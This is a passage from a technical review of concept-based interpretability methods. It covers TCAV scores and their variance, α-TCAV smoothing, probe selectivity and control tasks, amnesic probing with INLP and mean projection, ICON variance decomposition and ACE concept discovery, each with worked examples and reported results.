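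To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, the team tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could rely on the picture. They then fitted one vector to each class's pictures and another to captions on a background of shuffled pixels, and compared the vectors' TCAV scores with the accuracies.

For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the picture concept always had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the score for the picture concept. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper, though they cover only a few classes and two concepts that are much easier to tell apart than, for example, regular and irregular blood vessels.

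The team also used these networks to test saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel matters to a prediction. They showed 50 people recruited online pictures with saliency maps from a network trained with either 0% or 100% noise. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network's prediction.

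People shown the saliency maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, people either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or chose the wrong one. They were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants didn't see any TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people would interpret them.

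The last application was to a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny aneurysms or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for one they don't.

For level 1, the scores partly departed from the doctors' rules. HMA, a category of aneurysms, had a fairly high score even though it is more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 cases as level 2, which Kim and colleagues considered consistent with the HMA score. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1.

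A high TCAV score for level 1 means that a step towards HMA raises the level 1 output, which on its own would make a grade of level 1 more likely. Explaining why the network chooses level 2 instead would require knowing whether the same step raises the level 2 output by more, which TCAV scores don't measure.

### Votes near zero

The TCAV score uses only the sign of the derivative for each image. A fitted vector varies less as the number of random examples grows, as the previous section explained, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They saw this for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in a network trained on ImageNet, and suspected that images with derivatives close to zero were responsible.

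Schnoor and colleagues work out the effect in *α-TCAV* (2026). For a single image, they treat the measured derivative as normally distributed around a true value μ, with variance σ²/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples used to fit the vector. The probability of a yes vote is then

Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With σ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

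| Examples | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 54% | 50% |
| 400 | 98% | 58% | 50% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 84% | 50% |

If the true derivative is zero, adding examples brings the measured derivative closer to zero, but its sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative, so the vote stays random. If the true derivative is close to zero but not exactly zero, the vote eventually settles, but this can take far more examples than anyone is likely to collect.

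Having many images in the class doesn't necessarily average this out, because they all use the same vector. Suppose 40% of a class's images have similar gradients and derivatives close to zero. A small change in the vector can flip the sign of all those derivatives at once and change the TCAV score by 0.4.

The usual way to reduce the variance is to split the examples into batches, fit a vector to each batch and average the scores, which Schnoor and colleagues call Multi-TCAV. But each vector is noisier because it uses fewer examples, and this pulls the average towards 0.5. If a small step along a vector fitted to all the examples would raise the prediction for an image 98% of the time, a step along a vector fitted to a fifth of them would raise it only 81% of the time.

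### A smoother score

Schnoor and colleagues propose letting each image contribute a number between 0 and 1 to the score, instead of only 0 or 1. In their method, α-TCAV, the contribution is Φ(α*S*), which is 0.5 when the derivative *S* is zero and approaches 1 as *S* increases and 0 as it decreases. The parameter α sets how sharp this transition is. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, while a very small one makes every image contribute about 0.5.

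A derivative of 0.2 may be reliable for one image and mostly noise for another, so the team recommends setting the sharpness separately for each image. The score for a class of *m* images becomes

(1/*m*) Σ Φ(κ *S*/τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of that image's derivative over repeated fits of the vector, and κ is a sharpness setting shared by all the images. If *g* is the image's gradient and Σ_v is the covariance matrix of the fitted vector, τ² = *g*ᵀΣ_v*g*.

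The five images from the earlier example show what this does. Suppose the two entries of the vector vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) differ by one standard deviation in each entry. Then τ is 0.2 times the length of the gradient. With κ = 1, the contributions are:

| Gradient for the image | With (0.6, 0.8) | With (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
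| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (−2, 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.72** | **0.65** |

Changing the vector now moves the score by 0.07 instead of 0.2. The third image still accounts for the largest change, but it no longer switches from a full yes to a full no.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, each contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive, given the measured one. With κ = 1/√(*s* − 1), the score has the same average as Multi-TCAV with *s* batches, but it uses only one vector and its variance is never higher. When an image's true derivative is zero, the variance is about a third lower.

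These results assume that the measured derivative for a given image is normally distributed, which is reasonable with many examples. They also assume that the covariance of the vector is known, though in practice people have to estimate it. The probability interpretation further assumes that every value of the true derivative was equally likely before measurement. The "true" derivative is the one for the vector that unlimited examples from the same source would give, so if that vector doesn't represent the concept, the probability doesn't apply to the concept.

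The team tested the method on bird photographs, using a network with fixed ResNet features and a non-linear classifier on top. They took ten attributes and ten species, fitted vectors to 40, 160 or 400 examples, and repeated each fit 250 times. Scores varied most with ordinary TCAV and least with the version matched to Multi-TCAV. The variance of ordinary TCAV also fell with more examples, so the levelling-off that Wenkmann and Garreau observed doesn't always happen.

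Each smoothed score had a rank correlation close to 1 with the score it was meant to match, so smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. It therefore offers little to someone who only wants to know which of several clearly different concepts matters most. It mainly helps with concepts near the borderline, and it helps anyone who reports the score itself.

The bird test also shows a limit of smoothing. Some attributes are more common in some species than in others, so a vector fitted to all the birds may partly represent species. A second, species-balanced reference vector, built by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species, sometimes gave quite different results from the first. With more examples, some smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference, as the random error shrank and hid less of the difference in direction.

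### False sensitivity from filter vectors

A stable score can also be wrong because the vector points in the wrong direction. In the previous section's two-unit case, the concept raises only the first unit, so the pattern vector is (1, 0), but the filter vector is (1, −0.8).

Suppose the class score depends only on the second unit, so its gradient is (0, 1) for every image. The concept has no effect on the second unit and therefore none on the score. The derivative along the pattern vector is correctly 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Along the filter vector, it is 1 × 0 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.8 for every image (−0.62 if the vector is scaled to length 1). The filter vector therefore gives a TCAV score of 0, which wrongly suggests that the concept counts against the class for every image.

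The significance test would make this worse. Refitting the filter would almost always give a negative second entry, so the score would be 0 nearly every time and the test result would be highly significant. Refitting the pattern vector would give a second entry slightly above or below zero at random. The scores would be 1 about as often as 0, averaging about 0.5, and the concept would usually, and correctly, fail the test. Smoothing wouldn't correct the filter's score either, since −0.8 isn't close to zero.

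The false effect can also change sign. If the noise covariance were −0.8 instead of 0.8, the filter would be (1, 0.8) and the TCAV score would be 1 instead of 0, even though the class score's gradient and the concept's effect on the activations would stay the same.

Pahde and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a similar two-unit simulation. They used a linear classifier whose output does not depend on the concept, then rotated the noise direction. The derivative along the pattern vector stayed at zero throughout, while the derivative along the filter rose and fell with the angle.

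They then tested real networks trained on their version of FunnyBirds, the cartoon birds whose class depends on a single part. All the other parts vary at random, so an accurate network must use the part that defines the class. The team measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. Since the score ranges from 0 to 1, the best possible result is a distance of 0.5.

| Network | Pattern vectors | Filter vectors |
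|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| ResNet18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most of the filters separated new images with an accuracy above 90%, so poor classification doesn't explain their shortfall. To find the cause, Pahde and colleagues mapped how much each position in the image contributed to the derivative. The contributions were concentrated on the relevant part of the bird when they used pattern vectors, but filters added many small contributions from elsewhere. For one wing concept in VGG16, the negative contributions from the rest of the image outweighed the positive ones from the wing, so the derivative had the wrong sign. In ResNet18, the contributions were positive across the whole image whichever vector the team used, which may be why the filters did as well as the patterns.

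The measure is lenient. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so a vector that got the direction of the effect wrong for every image would also get the best possible result. The bird experiment tested only concepts that the networks had to use, so the evidence that filters indicate an effect where none exists comes from the simulation.

The case for using pattern vectors in TCAV is still fairly strong, because the derivative depends directly on the vector's direction. However, pattern vectors can be entangled with other concepts.

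### Contradictions between layers

A concept's measured influence can also depend on which layer the researcher chooses. Nicolson and colleagues found examples of this in a network trained on Elements, their collection of generated images of coloured, textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the vector for "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Poor detection doesn't explain the contradiction, because the vectors for shapes classified new examples with at least 93% accuracy in every layer tested.

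They found a similar problem in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. In the deepest layer they tested, the concept "striped" appeared to support the classes "tiger" and "leopard". In earlier layers, the network's predictions for these classes didn't appear to be sensitive to stripes.

To find out how common such disagreements are, the team defined a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

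consistency = |2(*p* − 0.5)|

Here *p* is the share of layers in which the TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. The consistency is 1 if the score is on the same side of that average in every layer, 0.5 if eight layers split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a concept and a class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
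| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

If a coin toss decided the direction in each of eight layers, the mean consistency would be about 0.27, so the layers agree much more than they would by chance. But for about one pair in seven on ImageNet, and nearly one in four on Elements, a researcher who tested a single layer would have had a good chance of picking one that disagreed with several others.

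Nicolson and colleagues think vectors in different layers represent different components of the same concept. To get a rough idea of what each vector represents, they generated images whose activations extend as far as possible along it. For "car", images from earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and those from later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

Two vectors in different layers are equivalent if adding the first in the earlier layer has the same effect, for every input, as adding the second in the later layer. This is usually impossible. Suppose a unit feeds into a ReLU and the first vector raises the unit by 1. If the unit starts at 2, the ReLU's output rises from 2 to 3. If it starts at −3, the output stays at 0. No single vector added after the ReLU can match both cases. For smooth functions, equivalence is provably possible only if the layers in between compute a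 linear function, or a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector.

In the ResNet, the fitted vectors for "striped" were closer to equivalent than random vectors were, but they were not fully equivalent. Even adjusting the later vector to match the earlier one as closely as possible left some error.

The network is consistent even when its TCAV scores differ between layers. For any one image, a very small step along the concept vector in an earlier layer produces a small step in a later layer, and both steps change the output by the same amount. The scores differ because the vector fitted in the later layer points in a different direction from the step produced there. Each score can be correct for its own vector, but the two scores measure different things.

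The team advises fitting vectors in several layers and comparing the results. When the results conflict, there may be no way to decide between them. In their melanoma network, the vector for "ruler" scored above the random average in one layer and below it in another. The two vectors' accuracies differed by less than 1 percentage point, so the team drew no conclusion about whether rulers influenced the diagnosis.

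Scores that agree across layers can still be misleading. In the same network, the scores for many of the medical concepts were consistent across layers, whichever negative examples the team used, even though the vectors for these concepts either detected them poorly or probably represented something else. All the layers shared the same examples, so a flaw in the examples could affect every layer in the same way.

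### What a derivative leaves out

The TCAV score ignores the size of the effect. If the derivative is 0.001 for every image in a class, the score is 1. If it is 5 for half of the images and −0.1 for the other half, the score is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept, even though the concept strongly affects the prediction for half of the class. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size. α-TCAV does so only partly, because it compares the derivative with its sampling error. With enough examples, it would also give a score close to 1 for a derivative of 0.001.

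Averaging the derivatives would keep their size, but the sizes are hard to compare across layers. The concept vector has length 1 by convention, and a step of that length may be huge in a layer with small activations and negligible in one with large activations. A pattern vector left at its original length has a more natural scale, because one step along it is the average difference in activations between examples with the concept and examples without it.

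A full step is no longer a very small one, however, and the derivative may not predict what it does. Suppose the class score depends on the projection *x* onto the concept vector as

*x* − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1)

so that it rises until *x* reaches 1 and then falls. At *x* = 0.5, the score is 0.5 and the derivative is 1, so the concept appears to support the class. But a step of length 2 takes *x* to 2.5, where the score is 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = −0.5. The small step raises the score and the large one lowers it.

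The same problem affects the original example of stripes and zebras. Nearly all photos of zebras already show many stripes, so the derivative measures whether slightly more stripes would raise the zebra score. If the score has stopped rising by that point, the derivative could be close to zero or negative, even for a network that would fail to recognise a zebra without stripes.

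## Telling concepts a network uses from concepts that can merely be read out

The derivative in a TCAV score at least involves the network's output. Many studies, especially of language models, have relied on a simpler measurement, the accuracy of a probe. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. Its accuracy depends only on the activations and the labels, so it would be the same even if the later layers ignored the property.

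### Properties that were no help in training

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any decision. They then trained probes on these networks' representations of other sentences to tell past from present tense.

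For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for the same type trained on an equal number of examples in mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar when the team held constant the grammatical number of the subject or of the object.

Much of the information came from the networks' word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When that type of network started from random embeddings instead, probing accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. So a probe can detect information that a network got from pretraining, whether or not its current task requires it.

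The experiment shows that tense was useless during training, but not that the network doesn't use it. Because tense never varied, nothing in training penalized sensitivity to it, so a change of tense might still alter the network's answers.

### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task on its own, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving probes a second task with arbitrary answers. For part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. If they assigned "cat" the adverb tag, that was the right answer for "cat" in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by recognising individual words from their activations and memorising their tags.

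They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
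| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did almost as well on random tags as on real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Smaller hidden layers and fewer training examples helped limit memorisation, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

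Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe predict their parts of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises one of the two main objections to control tasks. It agrees that probes need a baseline but argues that this one doesn't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words.

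The other objection is to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for accuracy on random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task of this kind. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so the paper questions the assumption. Hewitt and Liang's own figures also count against a strict version of it, because the same kind of linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The score depends partly on how easily the probe can identify each word from the layer.

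Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the property or the probe's capacity. A difference of means has no adjustable capacity, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tests difference-of-means vectors against both random directions and random labels. It compares each result with the spread of scores under each control, because the two controls differ more in spread than in average.

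Even a highly selective probe may read information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output.

### Removing a property and checking the task

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by deleting that property from the activations. If the network then does its task worse, it was presumably using the property. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides.

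To delete the property, they trained a linear probe and removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's direction. For an activation *a* and a direction *w* of length 1, this leaves

*a* − (*a* · *w*)*w*

A new probe can often still find the property along another direction, so iterative nullspace projection (INLP) keeps training probes and removing the directions they use until a linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label.

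Deleting so many directions could harm the network whatever they represent, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was about 94% before any directions were deleted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
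| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the roughly 59% that always guessing the more common label would give, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Deleting information about the broad part of speech hurt them much more than deleting random directions did.

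In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting, which explains the 94%. With the word hidden, its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was deleted. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, against 57.5% for random directions, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, against 57.3%. So phrase boundaries may have a small effect when BERT has to predict the word from context. Deleting the broad part of speech lowered accuracy much more, to 33.3%, against 54.6% for random directions. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

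How much a network relies on a property also depends on the layer. When the word was masked, deleting its broad part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. A network may therefore rely most on a property where probes read it poorly, and have mostly finished using it by the layers where they read it well.

### Whether the removal is precise

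For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from a layer with 768 units. Removing that many could leave little other information, as the random control shows. Elazar and colleagues ran a second control in which they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its final step. This fully restored word accuracy for the broad part of speech but only raised it to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in that case INLP had removed other information too.

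Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and tried gentler ways of deleting a property. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. This direction is closely related to the pattern vector.

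| Removed from BERT | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP directions | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| As many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean-projection directions | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| As many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

In this replication, random removal did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the properties. Mean projection did far less damage, yet probes afterwards did at best slightly better than guessing the most common label. Removing equally many random directions had almost no effect, so the drops under mean projection are much better evidence that BERT uses the properties. LEACE, a method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use, gave similar results with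 somewhat smaller drops. BERT seems to depend on these properties, but much less than the original figures suggested.

Even if a method removes only one direction, a probe for a concept may also pick up the right answer when the concept tends to accompany it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

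A two-unit layer can illustrate the proof. Suppose the first unit records whether a sentence contains a negation such as "never", and the second records whether the sentence contradicts an earlier one. The network's decision depends only on the sign of the second unit, so the network doesn't use negation.

| Negation | Contradiction | Activation | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
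| Yes | No | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No | No | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No | Yes | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first unit is enough to detect negation. But a support vector machine, the kind of probe Elazar and colleagues used, finds the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples. With the direction (1, 0), the nearest examples are 1 away from the boundary. With (0.71, 0.71), they are 1.41 away, so the probe uses that direction instead. Removing it sets the second unit to zero for two of the four kinds of sentence, and the network can no longer classify those two kinds. Amnesic probing would therefore wrongly indicate that the network relies on negation.

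Giving the negation labels back wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a retrained final step adds 1 to the second unit for sentences with a negation and subtracts 1 for the others, it gets all four kinds right again. It would then look as though the network had been missing negation.

Mean projection does better here. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, the difference of the means lies along the first unit, and removing it leaves the second unit unchanged. If the first and third kinds make up 90% of sentences, the difference is (2.4, 1.6), and removing its direction lowers the second unit from 1 to 0.23 for the first kind. The network still gets the answer right, but a little noise could now change it. Contradiction itself helps to predict negation here, so any method that removes everything that predicts negation must also remove some information about contradiction.

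Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on language networks that they had trained not to use a concept, by giving them only examples with the same value for it. INLP should have left these networks' accuracy unchanged. In a test with negation and contradiction, much like the example, accuracy fell to chance whenever the two were correlated in the data used for the removal. A drop in accuracy after removal is therefore convincing evidence that a network uses the concept only if the concept and the task are nearly uncorrelated in that data, or if the researcher has shown that the method doesn't lower the accuracy of a network that doesn't use the concept.

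### The red triangles

TCAV takes a derivative along the vector without changing the activations, but correlated concepts can mislead it in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with versions of Elements, their dataset of generated images of shapes. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. They trained a network on each version and computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends on texture and shape but not on colour.

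For the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. For the second, "red" also scored high. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. If it had needed red to recognise the class, it should have missed some triangles of other colours.

An example with two units shows how the score could arise. Suppose one unit responds to red and the other to triangles. Every image with red contains a triangle, as do 40% of the images without red, so the pattern vector for "red" is (1, 0.6). If the class score rises with the second unit and does not depend on the first, the derivative along this vector is positive for every image, and the TCAV score is 1. That score is correct for the vector, but the vector represents triangles as well as red.

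Perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red might still raise the class score slightly. In this dataset red is reliable evidence of a triangle, so the network could have learned to use it as an extra clue. Recolouring the same triangle and comparing the class scores would show whether it did.

Comparing concept vectors with one another can reveal that a vector reflects more than its own concept. The cosine similarity between "red" and "triangle" was slightly positive in the second network. In a third, trained on images where red and triangles always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept. Vectors for different colours had negative similarities, since a shape could have only one colour. A vector for "red" therefore partly means "not blue" and "not green".

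### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An explanation such as "The network recognises bedrooms by their beds" assumes that the network can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how well a linear classifier could learn the concepts in Broden from an image network's features. They compared the results with how well a scene classifier recognised the 365 kinds of scene in the Places365 photographs. They used normalised average precision, which is high when images with the concept rank above images without it, and adjusts for how common the concept is.

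The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. The difference also appeared within individual explanations. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, with five concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For each of the ten scenes examined, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene.

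Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. However, their comparison is somewhat uneven, because the scene scores come from a network trained in full to recognise scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on the fixed features of a network trained on ImageNet. Features from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results, but linear classifiers on those fixed features could still miss a concept that the network stores in a non-linear way.

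A network can also build a reliable decision from unreliable concepts. Suppose it has nine independent clues, each with an average value one standard deviation higher in bathrooms than in other scenes. Each clue alone identifies a bathroom with 69% accuracy. If the network adds them up, the average total is nine of those standard deviations higher in bathrooms, but the total's own standard deviation is only three times that of a single clue, so accuracy reaches about 93%. The network uses every clue, even though each is harder to read out than the class.

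The finding is a reason not to treat a poorly learned vector as if it represented its label, though it doesn't show that networks ignore these concepts. For example, bathrooms are easier to recognise than bathtubs, so a classifier trained to find bathtubs may partly be finding bathrooms. Using that classifier's vector to explain a prediction of "bathroom" would then be circular.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

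Probes and concept vectors usually deal with one concept at a time, so each can receive credit that belongs to another. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, consider all the concepts together. They estimate how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, given the others and the outcome, which is the correct answer for each input. The method has five steps:

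1. Collect the activations for a set of labelled inputs in one table, and the concepts and outcome in another. Rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Use partial least squares to find a weighted combination of units and a weighted combination of concepts that have the largest possible covariance. Each list of weights has length 1.
3. Subtract from each table the part that its own combination explains, and look for another pair. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
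4. For each pair, predict the combination of units from the concepts, adding them one at a time in order of their weights in the pair, largest first. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones left unexplained.
5. Multiply these credits by the combination's share of the layer's variance, and add them up over all the pairs. The remainder is the unexplained share.

The fourth step determines what happens when concepts overlap. Suppose a combination of units has a correlation of 0.8 with a person's sex and 0.5 with income, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6. Sex comes first and explains 0.8² = 64% of the variance. Income alone would explain 0.5² = 25%, but adding it after sex raises the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, so income gets almost no credit.

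### How well ICON separates concepts

Rane and colleagues tested the method on simulated images, for which they could calculate how much each concept contributed to each layer. They trained 90 small networks and drew 30 concepts for each from a pool of 100, 85 of which had no influence on the image. They measured error by comparing how each method divided importance among the concepts with the true division. An error of 0 means the two match, and an error of 0.34 means 34% of the total importance went to the wrong concepts.

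| Layer | ICON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON did better mainly because it assigned little importance to irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. When that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to such concepts rose at least eightfold, while ICON's rose by at most a fifth. Some of the probes' error comes from the comparison itself, since their scores aren't shares of variance.

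The true values in this test describe what a layer represents, which isn't always what the network later uses. Two layers before the output, 72–84% of the true importance belonged to image features with no bearing on the answer, but at the output those features accounted for 1–2%. A large ICON share in an early layer therefore isn't evidence that the network uses the concept. The paper recommends following a concept through the layers to see whether its share persists to the output.

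They did this with networks that diagnose skin cancer. They trained one on images without microscope lenses, then tested it on images in which they had added a lens to between 10% and 90% of the melanomas. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens under 1% of the importance that it assigned to concepts and diagnoses. The linear probe gave it up to 12%, and this share rose as the lens became a better predictor of melanoma. When they also trained networks on images with added lenses, ICON's figure for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43% as the share of training melanomas with a lens rose from 0 to 90%.

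The first result depends on the assumption that the correct figure is zero because the network had never seen a lens. But a dark ring around a lesion might still affect the network's output, since it, like the networks that saw only the past tense, never had the chance to learn to ignore lenses. The second result is stronger because the team measured each network's reliance on lenses separately. Adding lenses to the test images raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the fewest lenses and by 7.0 points for the one trained with the most.

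Another test used a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while the linear probe also pointed to the outcome and several health-related concepts. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which supports ICON's attribution.

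### What ICON takes for granted

Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is a convention, since the data can't determine which of two overlapping concepts it belongs to. It works well when one concept is clearly stronger. But if two concepts have correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with a combination of units, and 0.9 with each other, the first gets about 50% of the variance and the second 2%, and a slightly different sample could reverse them. The same rule applies to the outcome, so if a network relies on an artifact that almost always accompanies melanoma in the test data, ICON may attribute the shared variance to the diagnosis and miss the shortcut. A low score is more reassuring when the concept and the outcome are only weakly correlated.

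ICON also detects only linear relationships. If a concept raises a unit's activation for half of the inputs and lowers it equally for the other half, the covariance between the concept and the unit is zero. ICON then attributes nothing to the concept, even if later layers use it, and counts its contribution as unexplained, along with that of any concept left out of the analysis. In the skin-cancer networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer tested, so the percentages for the lens describe only how ICON divided the fairly small remainder.

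The unexplained share also doesn't capture everything missing from the list. In the example of sex and income, leaving out sex would raise the unexplained share from 36% to 75%, and income would get the other 25%. The larger unexplained share suggests that the list is incomplete, but the result doesn't show that income is standing in for sex.

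## Finding vectors without labelled concepts

CAVs, probes and ICON won't reveal that a network uses a concept unless someone thinks to test for it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) found that the most important concept for an image classifier's "basketball" class was the players' jerseys, though most people would test for the ball. Of the 50 training images the team checked for the class, 48 contained a jersey.

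They found the jerseys with a discovery method, which extracts vectors from the activations. People then work out what the vectors represent.

### Clustering pieces of images

Their method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), looks for groups of similar image pieces within one class. A researcher:

1. cuts about 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image, to capture textures, object parts and whole objects;
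2. resizes each segment, runs it through the network and records its activation at one layer;
3. groups the activations with k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and discards segments that are far from their centre;
4. computes a TCAV score for each group, using its segments as the concept examples.

The centre of each group serves as its concept vector, as the review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes.

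Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes. In one test, about 30 people picked the odd one out of six image pieces. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Naming the groups was harder. When people described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

The team also scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so it could recognise those classes without the usual arrangement of parts.

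ACE assigns each segment to one group, so a segment showing a dog's ear against grass counts as either ear or grass. It also discards segments that fit no group well, which can remove a concept that appears in only a few images.

### Factorising activations into parts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replaced the clustering with a method that lets one piece of an image contain several concepts. Their framework is called ICE. It collects activations in a matrix *A*, with a row for each image patch and a column for each unit. After a ReLU, none of the numbers is negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates *A* by a product of two smaller matrices:

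*A* ≈ *UW*

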